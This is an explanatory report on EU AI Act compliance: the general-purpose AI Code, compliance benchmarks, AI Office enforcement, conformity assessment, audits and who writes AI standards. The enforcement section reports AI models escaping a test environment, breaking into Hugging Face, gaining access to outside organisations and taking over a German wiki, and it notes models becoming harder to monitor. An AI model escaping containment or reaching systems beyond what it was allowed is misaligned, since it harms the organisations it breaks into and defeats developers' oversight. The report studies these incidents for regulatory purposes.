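Meta had already announced its refusal to sign when the first signatures came in. In April, the European Commission counted 28 full signatories. Eight have since left the list and one has joined, but none of the eight was a leading developer. The absence of Meta and the main Chinese developers is a more serious gap than these departures.

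### Can benchmarks test for compliance?

The Code leaves the choice of tests largely to the provider. In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI proposed a more specific approach in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024). They derived technical requirements from six of the Act's ethical principles, such as robustness and fairness, and matched these with 27 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They tested 12 language models. Reuters reported that models from five large developers all averaged at least 0.75 out of 1, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.46 on discriminatory output.

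The legal meaning of that 0.46 is unclear, because the Act sets no pass mark for it and many of the requirements come from articles on high-risk systems, which don't bind the provider of a model as such. A model could do badly on fairness without its provider breaching Article 53 or 55. Even a model that did well could mark down applicants with career gaps once a vendor had built it into a hiring tool, because the benchmark never tested that task.

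Some tests also matched their requirements only loosely. To assess interpretability, COMPL-AI measured calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is useful, but it may be unable to give a rejected applicant a single true reason for its answer. The researchers acknowledged such difficulties and presented their work as a first step.

The Code's focus on systemic risks revealed a different gap, in what popular benchmarks test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from these benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter for the Code. Most of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. A compliance score built from those benchmarks would therefore have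 missed some of the main risks that Article 55 is meant to address. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to test for such behaviour, which is why the Code lists other methods, such as red-teaming and simulations, and requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Until then, it depended on providers to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give access to Claude Mythos.

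The AI Office can now demand information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, and its access may extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the high-risk rules, 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

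The powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In late August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

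OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

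By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission has not yet fined any model provider under the Act.

A case might fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that it never released, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. The Commission could reply that, under a recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and that both companies signed a Code that covers a model's entire life, including development. Neither a recital nor a voluntary code can create a duty, but the exemption would be harder to claim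 for tests on a model that was already on the market.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the reporting deadlines depend on harm, so there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequence. These incidents may be the most useful to learn about, since there is still time to prevent the harmful ones.

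### Flexible, or too weak?

One argument for the Code is speed. The experts finished it in about nine months, while CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for standards for high-risk systems. The Code also ties many commitments to the state of the art, and its drafters called for regular reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates. A formal standard could hardly keep up with models that change every few months. Although the drafters consulted industry, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

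Critics reply that companies can leave the code, and that those who stay largely assess themselves. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, described conflicting interests and growing political pressure during the drafting. Even the simpler duties have been hard to enforce. In January 2026, Digital Watch reported in *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* that major developers' disclosures remained vague. In November, three campaign groups argued in an open letter, also signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify them.

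The objection about self-assessment is right, but replacing the Code with a harmonised standard wouldn't resolve it. The draft European standard on risk management also lets the provider set its own limits, and a listed standard would make it harder for the AI Office to challenge them. Refusing to sign the Code gives a company less freedom than it seems to, because Article 55 binds Meta as much as Google. Two other weaknesses are more urgent. The AI Office gets most of its information from the companies it supervises, though it can reduce this dependence by evaluating models itself. It may also have no power over a model until somebody sells it, and only legislators can reliably fix that, by expressly applying Article 55 to powerful models that a company uses or tests internally.

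## Who checks compliance, and do the checks work?

Only the vendor has to check the CV software against the AI Act before it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment, and no notified body takes part. Outsiders get involved later, if an authority inspects the software or a customer insists on an ISO certificate.

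### How the vendor assesses itself

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The vendor first checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. If all three checks succeed, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

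Annex VI does not require the person who examines the documentation to be independent of the people who wrote it. The engineer who set the 3-point limit for career gaps could also decide that the limit is good enough. A careful vendor would adopt the ISO/IEC 42001 rule that internal auditors must be impartial.

### When a notified body is involved

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which a provider may need a notified body, but a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements can choose to assess itself. The Commission has so far listed only the standard on quality management, so a company that wants to sell a new face-recognition system in December 2027 will need a notified body unless the Commission lists more standards first. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority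 acts as the notified body.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus, clarifies that a manufacturer with the option to rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body keeps it when adding high-risk AI to a product. But the manufacturer must then apply standards or common specifications that also cover all the AI requirements.

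A notified body can examine more than paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again.

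These powers matter because an assessor who looks mainly at a company's procedures can miss a dangerous product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, assessed its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical-device law of the time to make surprise visits or examine devices. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

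### How a firm earns an ISO certificate

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the companies that certify AI management systems. It adds rules on AI expertise and audit time to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. A national accreditation body can check whether a company meets these rules. Buyers have good reason to ask whether a company is accredited, because companies without accreditation can also issue certificates.

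The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's main documents, including its scope and statement of applicability, and decide whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the vendor does what the documents describe. They might pick one release of the CV software and ask for its career-gap test. The vendor must deal with any serious failure before it gets the certificate. Auditors then return at least once a year and repeat the full audit before the three-year certificate expires.

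| | Self-assessment | Notified body | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | An independent body designated by a state | A certification body, preferably an accredited one |
| What they examine | Quality system and technical documentation | The same, plus data, further tests and sometimes the model | The management system, within the scope the firm chose |
| When they check again | After a substantial modification | At periodic audits and after relevant changes | Every year, with a full audit every three |
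| Who pays | The provider | The provider | The firm |
| Effect under the Act | Allows sale | Allows sale | None |

A CV vendor with an ISO certificate will therefore see outside auditors more often than the Act requires.

### Who supervises the tool after sale

National market surveillance authorities take over once a system is on the market. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes their powers to obtain documentation, datasets and source code, to monitor systems remotely, and to demand corrections. Equality bodies can also request a vendor's files, but since the Omnibus they have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the vendor if necessary.

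A rejected applicant can also complain to the authority. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but does not entitle her to a decision on her case. The GDPR is stronger here because it lets people go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and those that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. As exceptions to the first group, national authorities are responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts and some police, border and financial uses.

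A vendor that builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model answers to a national authority. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, it would answer to the AI Office, while an employer that bought the tool would still answer to a national authority. Having the AI Office supervise such tools makes sense for problems that start in the model, but an applicant may not know which authority to approach. A national authority that suspects a system supervised by the AI Office of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

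For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. Companies that defy it face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, which would give other vendors some of the detail missing from the Act.

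### How large are the fines?

Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching most duties on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies.

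The Omnibus extended the lower maximum, except for banned practices, to "small mid-cap" companies, which have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules fell from €15 million to €3 million. A vendor with thirty employees and a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000, and losing the right to sell its only product would probably hurt it more.

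### Are the authorities ready?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the Act, counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress, and six had designated neither. Germany and France had only draft laws. In March, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) had found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against states that are late.

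National arrangements also vary. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Under the Irish model, people who already know each industry oversee its AI, but all 15 bodies need AI expertise.

The AI Office has few technical staff for its new powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget negotiations.

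Notified bodies may be an even tighter bottleneck. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in 2026 that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then have them assess every medical device with high-risk AI. Team-NB's members do this work, so it has an interest in the rules, but it also has experience of earlier reforms that left manufacturers waiting.

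The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to one of its recitals, this power lasts only 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin in August 2028. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. The Commission should clarify soon whether the power expires, because a manufacturer that books the wrong assessor could miss the August date.

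### What have authorities done since August 2026?

Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the systems it supervises and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But neither the Office nor any national authority appears to have announced a fine, ban or recall of an AI system under the Act. In October, Euronews called the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic a "first enforcement test" (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), but these mainly concern models rather than AI systems.

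According to Uuk, national governments compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November. Four quiet months are little evidence of how well the Act will work, since its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The best evidence on compulsory checks of hiring software comes from New York.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares either how often candidates are selected or how often they score above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The law sets no pass mark. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to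 $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decision can conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

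Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the American four-fifths threshold. The tools may have been that fair, but the published audits are probably not typical, because employers with worse results had good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law did not cover it.

Official checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to test it, staff misdirected 75% of their calls about hiring tools.

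On paper, the AI Act closes New York's largest loophole, because a tool that profiles applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The vendor also has to register the tool, so authorities will have a list to start from. But the Act is weaker than the New York law in that it requires neither an independent audit of a hiring tool nor a public summary of the results. An EU authority that waits for complaints will probably receive as few as New York's did, because most applicants can't tell that software treated them unfairly.

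### What older certificates achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on its effects, and there seems to be no published study comparing the products of certified and uncertified AI firms. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has a similar structure and dates from 1996. *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2018) reviews 94 papers on it. Most reported benefits, including better environmental performance, but results varied and many studies relied on what managers said about their own companies. Firms that choose certification may also have been better managed from the start.

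Some firms earn a certificate without changing much. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed 172 companies in China certified under ISO 9000, the family of quality standards. All had passed an audit, but they differed in how closely they followed the standard day to day. Companies followed it more closely when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and were likely to punish failures.

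This finding applies well to hiring software, because the vendor's customers are employers, who will notice if the CV tool crashes but have little reason to check its career-gap test. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore likely to improve reliability and record-keeping more than fairness. Bias is also harder to check than pollution, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions directly but must decide which applicants were qualified before measuring bias in hiring.

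Who hires an auditor can strongly affect what the auditor reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that needed yearly pollution audits. Ordinarily each plant chose and paid its auditor, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their plants cut pollution.

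Certification bodies and notified bodies for AI have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they assess choose and pay them. Accreditation and state supervision should restrain them, and both may be stricter in Europe than they were in Gujarat. Even so, the Gujarat experiment is a reason not to assume that an assessor is independent just because the word appears on a certificate.

### Compliance costs and sandboxes

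The most widely quoted cost estimates come from a 2021 study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, and from the Commission's own assessment of its proposal. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Renda's team estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

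On these figures, a CV vendor that already had a suitable quality system would spend roughly €9,000 to €14,500 on its tool, and one starting from nothing would spend €202,000 to €345,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed Act, predicted that it would cost €31 billion in total over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems and that companies already do some of the work. All these estimates predate the final Act, the standards and the simplifications for smaller firms, so they are a better guide to what drives the cost than to what a vendor will pay in 2027.

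A small vendor with a turnover of €4 million faces a maximum fine of €120,000, which is less than the estimated cost of a new quality system. A vendor that thought only about fines might risk not complying, so authorities need to be willing to take tools off the market.

Regulatory sandboxes are meant to make compliance cheaper. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests its system, sometimes on real users, for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The authority won't fine a company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The Omnibus gave each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, a year later than planned. It also allows the AI Office to set up its own for the systems it supervises.

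Spain was early to run a sandbox pilot, choosing twelve high-risk systems in 2025, and its AI agency drew on the work for its compliance guides. The guides may help many more vendors than the twelve who took part, but they don't show whether the systems became safer or fairer. Better data exist for finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that British firms entering the financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. This suggests that sandboxes reassure investors, which helps start-ups, but it doesn't show whether they protect people affected by AI systems, such as job applicants.

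### Should outsiders check more systems before sale?

The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring tools and the rest of Annex III without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Supporters of an extension can point to the vendor's conflict of interest. An outside assessor could run the career-gap test on CVs the vendor had never seen and refuse approval. New York's experience also suggests that companies use whatever discretion the law leaves them.

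The practical objections are serious. There may be too few notified bodies even for medical devices, and extending their work in 2027 could keep good tools off the market along with bad ones. An assessor could catch a vendor that skipped the career-gap test or misreported the result. But without an official limit, the assessor would struggle to reject a vendor that had chosen a lenient one.

Inspections after sale would need fewer experts, because an authority could pick a sample of registered tools. There is good evidence for random inspections in workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more in the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Bias is harder to count than injuries, so the effect on hiring tools could well be smaller.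 But authorities could begin inspections in December 2027 without waiting for more notified bodies.

Outside assessment before sale would be worth adding for the most widely used hiring tools once there is capacity, provided that vendors can't choose their own assessors. The Omnibus already contains a model for this. When a system the AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts a notified body to carry it out on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays.

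## Who writes the standards, and should they decide questions of rights?

Anyone assessing the CV software, inside or outside the firm, will rely heavily on standards from JTC 21, the European committee on AI. Nobody elected its experts, their meetings are closed, and the public can't look up who employs them. This would matter little if the experts decided only technical details such as log formats, but critics object that they also decide how far software may disadvantage people, which critics think legislators and courts should decide.

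### The objection to private rule-making

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), within months of the Commission's proposal. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. These bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, the European Parliament could not veto their standards, and groups that speak for affected people often lacked the means to take part.

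In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt considered what a committee can do when it meets a moral question. It can answer the question itself, without democratic authority, or it can write down what people already agree on and leave the rest open. They found that one major standards body had usually done the second. The developer then ends up answering the question, and everyone else may have a false sense of safety.

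The European drafts mostly leave open how much bias is acceptable, and the one on risk management lets the vendor of the CV software choose its own limit. The common objection that engineers writing the standards decide this in private is therefore mostly wrong about these drafts. But leaving the limit to vendors may be worse for applicants, because JTC 21 has to hold a public enquiry on its drafts, while a vendor can set its limit in a management meeting.

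The committee makes some decisions about rights, often through small choices of wording. For example, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 recommends consulting people about their rights but doesn't require it. JTC 21's definition of severity also affects which rights violations a vendor treats as serious.

Laux and colleagues instead recommend "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with legitimate authority over a particular use would then decide what is acceptable. A hospital's ethics committee could make that decision well. In recruitment, the decision would usually fall to the employer, whose interests differ from the applicants', and no committee represents rejected applicants. Disclosure would still help them if equality bodies and journalists could read the figures.

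### How good are the replies?

Standards are voluntary for the vendor, at least on paper, as defenders of the system point out. But European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following harmonised standards can in practice be a company's only way to show compliance. Job applicants also can't choose which standard a hiring tool follows.

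A better reply is that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write the details. Few members of parliament could specify a test for data poisoning. This justifies letting committees write the test methods but not set the limits, because technical knowledge can't determine how many points an applicant may lose for a career gap.

The European Commission also checks the standards before listing them, and supervises them more closely than most standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The reviewers found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

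The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which suits ordinary products better than rights. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard on bias can hardly do both, because somebody has to interpret the word "appropriate" before a tester can apply it. The checklist also calls for requirements that concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 covers how a company organises itself, so the Commission presumably relaxed that criterion when it listed the standard.

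The Commission's powers over content are limited too. It says it cannot interfere in the technical substance of a standard that was properly developed and matches the law. After a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing, so Parliament still has no veto.

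The remaining reply is that courts have the last word. The Court of Justice has considerably strengthened this argument in two cases that did not involve AI.

### Standards as part of EU law

In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a European standard for crushed stone, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has listed it, even though a private body wrote it. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swells, and the building cracked. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court also required the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. It added that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone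 was good enough under the contract.

A national court could therefore ask the Court of Justice what a clause in a future standard on bias means. This safeguard is real but slow. The applicant would first need to learn that software had rejected her and that a standard was relevant, and then pay for a case. The ruling also concerned only the meaning of a standard, so it did not settle whether the Court would strike one down for protecting rights too weakly. It might be easier to challenge the Commission's decision to list the standard, although EU law gives campaign groups little scope to do so.

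The second case, brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, was about the right to read standards. In 2018 the two groups asked the Commission for four of them, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice, disagreed. According to Ducato (2023), she argued that harmonised standards are acts of the EU's institutions and that the rule of law requires free access to them. She also doubted whether copyright would protect the contested standards even if they were classified differently.

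The Court's ruling of March 2024 was narrower. It overturned the refusal because the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial interests of the standards bodies, but it did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted. Someone who gets a standard from the Commission therefore can't assume they may republish it.

Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers expected a "full reset" of European standardisation, because national bodies could no longer sell harmonised standards for large sums. Veale wondered whether the Commission would start paying for standards, license them or publish them itself. No reset has followed so far, and the national bodies still sell standards. People who want free access generally have to apply for it, which can take months, so a vendor with a product to launch will probably buy the standard. The Commission received one application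 for a list of standards in May 2024, and that November the applicants' representative was asking it to review the outcome (European Commission, 2025).

Timing limits the ruling's value for the AI Act more than price does. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is listed, which would leave drafts, minutes and agendas outside the ruling. On that view, citizens gained the right to read EN 18286 for free on 14 October 2026, nine months after the deadline for comments on the draft and too late to influence the standard.

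### What about texts that belong to ISO?

Free access is harder to arrange when a European standard reuses international material. ISO and IEC sell their standards worldwide and don't depend on the EU for their authority. They dispute the Commission's right to release their texts under the 2024 ruling, and late that year they took the Commission to the General Court.

The AI standards raise this problem in two ways. Some clauses of the EN 18286 draft are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone who gets the European standard from the Commission would therefore also get some of ISO's wording, which could slightly reduce sales of ISO/IEC 42001. The draft on logging goes further by making a separate document, ISO/IEC 24970, part of its requirements. If the Commission lists that draft, a vendor will need ISO/IEC 24970 to apply it, even though the Commission will not have listed ISO/IEC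 24970 itself.

The Court's reasoning suggests that people should be able to read both the European text and the international one, because the legal effect of the first would depend on the second. ISO could reply that a private document sold in more than 160 countries doesn't become EU law just because a European committee cites it. Until a court settles this, free access to the logging standard could cover only the European text.

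*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, asks that the Commission be able to require standards to be drafted exclusively within the European system. This would avoid the dispute and keep European rights questions away from international committees, whose members need not share the EU's values. However, companies that sell in several markets might have to keep two sets of logs where one would do.

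### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a campaign group that investigates lobbying, published the best-known count of the committee's members in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). It found that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. Several members worked for large American firms, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

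JTC 21 publishes no membership list, so CEO had to work out affiliations itself. Even participants who log in to the committee's online platform can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. CEO's count therefore probably contains some errors, and nobody outside the committee can say how many. Consultants are especially hard to classify because their clients may be AI companies, public bodies or both.

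According to the European Commission, a 2025 questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That can't be true of the same people if companies and consultancies made up 55%. The two counts may have classified people differently, since a self-employed consultant could count as corporate for CEO and as independent in the questionnaire. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Outsiders can't check because the results are on the members' platform.

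Neither figure measures influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and draft clauses, while a charity's expert may have one afternoon a week for several standards. But the national standards bodies cast the formal votes, so a company can't outvote them by sending many experts.

The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, but the applicants, patients and borrowers whom the standards are supposed to protect don't use standards. EU law therefore gives four organisations a recognised role in standardisation, and the EU helps to fund them. The grants below are yearly averages reported by the Commission and cover all of the organisations' work on standards, from toys to machinery.

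| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins several working groups |

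An SBS representative leads the group behind EN 18286, and ETUC and SBS proposed the task group on inclusiveness that JTC 21 created in January 2023. Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take an active part. But the small companies SBS represents have commercial interests too, and many will sell high-risk AI, so SBS doesn't balance industry in the way ANEC does. The trade unions get the least money, which is striking given how much high-risk AI is used to hire and manage workers.

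ETUC coordinates a public newsletter about the committee's work that had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. But the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. A union expert can therefore argue for a clause inside the committee but can't show the draft to the workers it would affect.

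A 2025 Commission evaluation of the whole standards system found that such organisations still struggle with long procedures, high costs and a shortage of people who understand standardisation. The emergency drafting group of October 2025 probably didn't help them, because CEN-CENELEC wanted it to consist of "already-active experts", which favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

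### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) asked the European Commission about this in December 2024. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standardisation and said the Commission was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". In May 2025 CEO asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them.

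CEO had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. These demands resemble the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September, with thirteen questions and a request to inspect documents. She remarked that the Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with recent case law.

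In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission now recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content belonged to CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the expert-group rules because they bar members with a conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI.

This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but it doesn't answer the request for disclosure, because requiring experts to name their employers and clients would exclude nobody. The Commission said it would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That concern makes sense for draft standards, which national bodies sell, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales.

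In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho praised the Commission's detailed reply, but she too considered transparency unresolved. The Commission had argued that the 2024 ruling gave no right to see minutes or agendas. She replied that the Court had not addressed whether a public interest might justify releasing them or the list of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

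The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

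The European Ombudsman announced this two days later under the title "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". CEO won the argument about openness but not the case, although the title could suggest that it had won the case too. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, which can only encourage CEN and CENELEC, so the minutes may well stay closed. The inquiry's firmest result is that the Commission accepted its own responsibility in writing, which critics can quote the next time it lists a weak standard.

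### A new standardisation regulation

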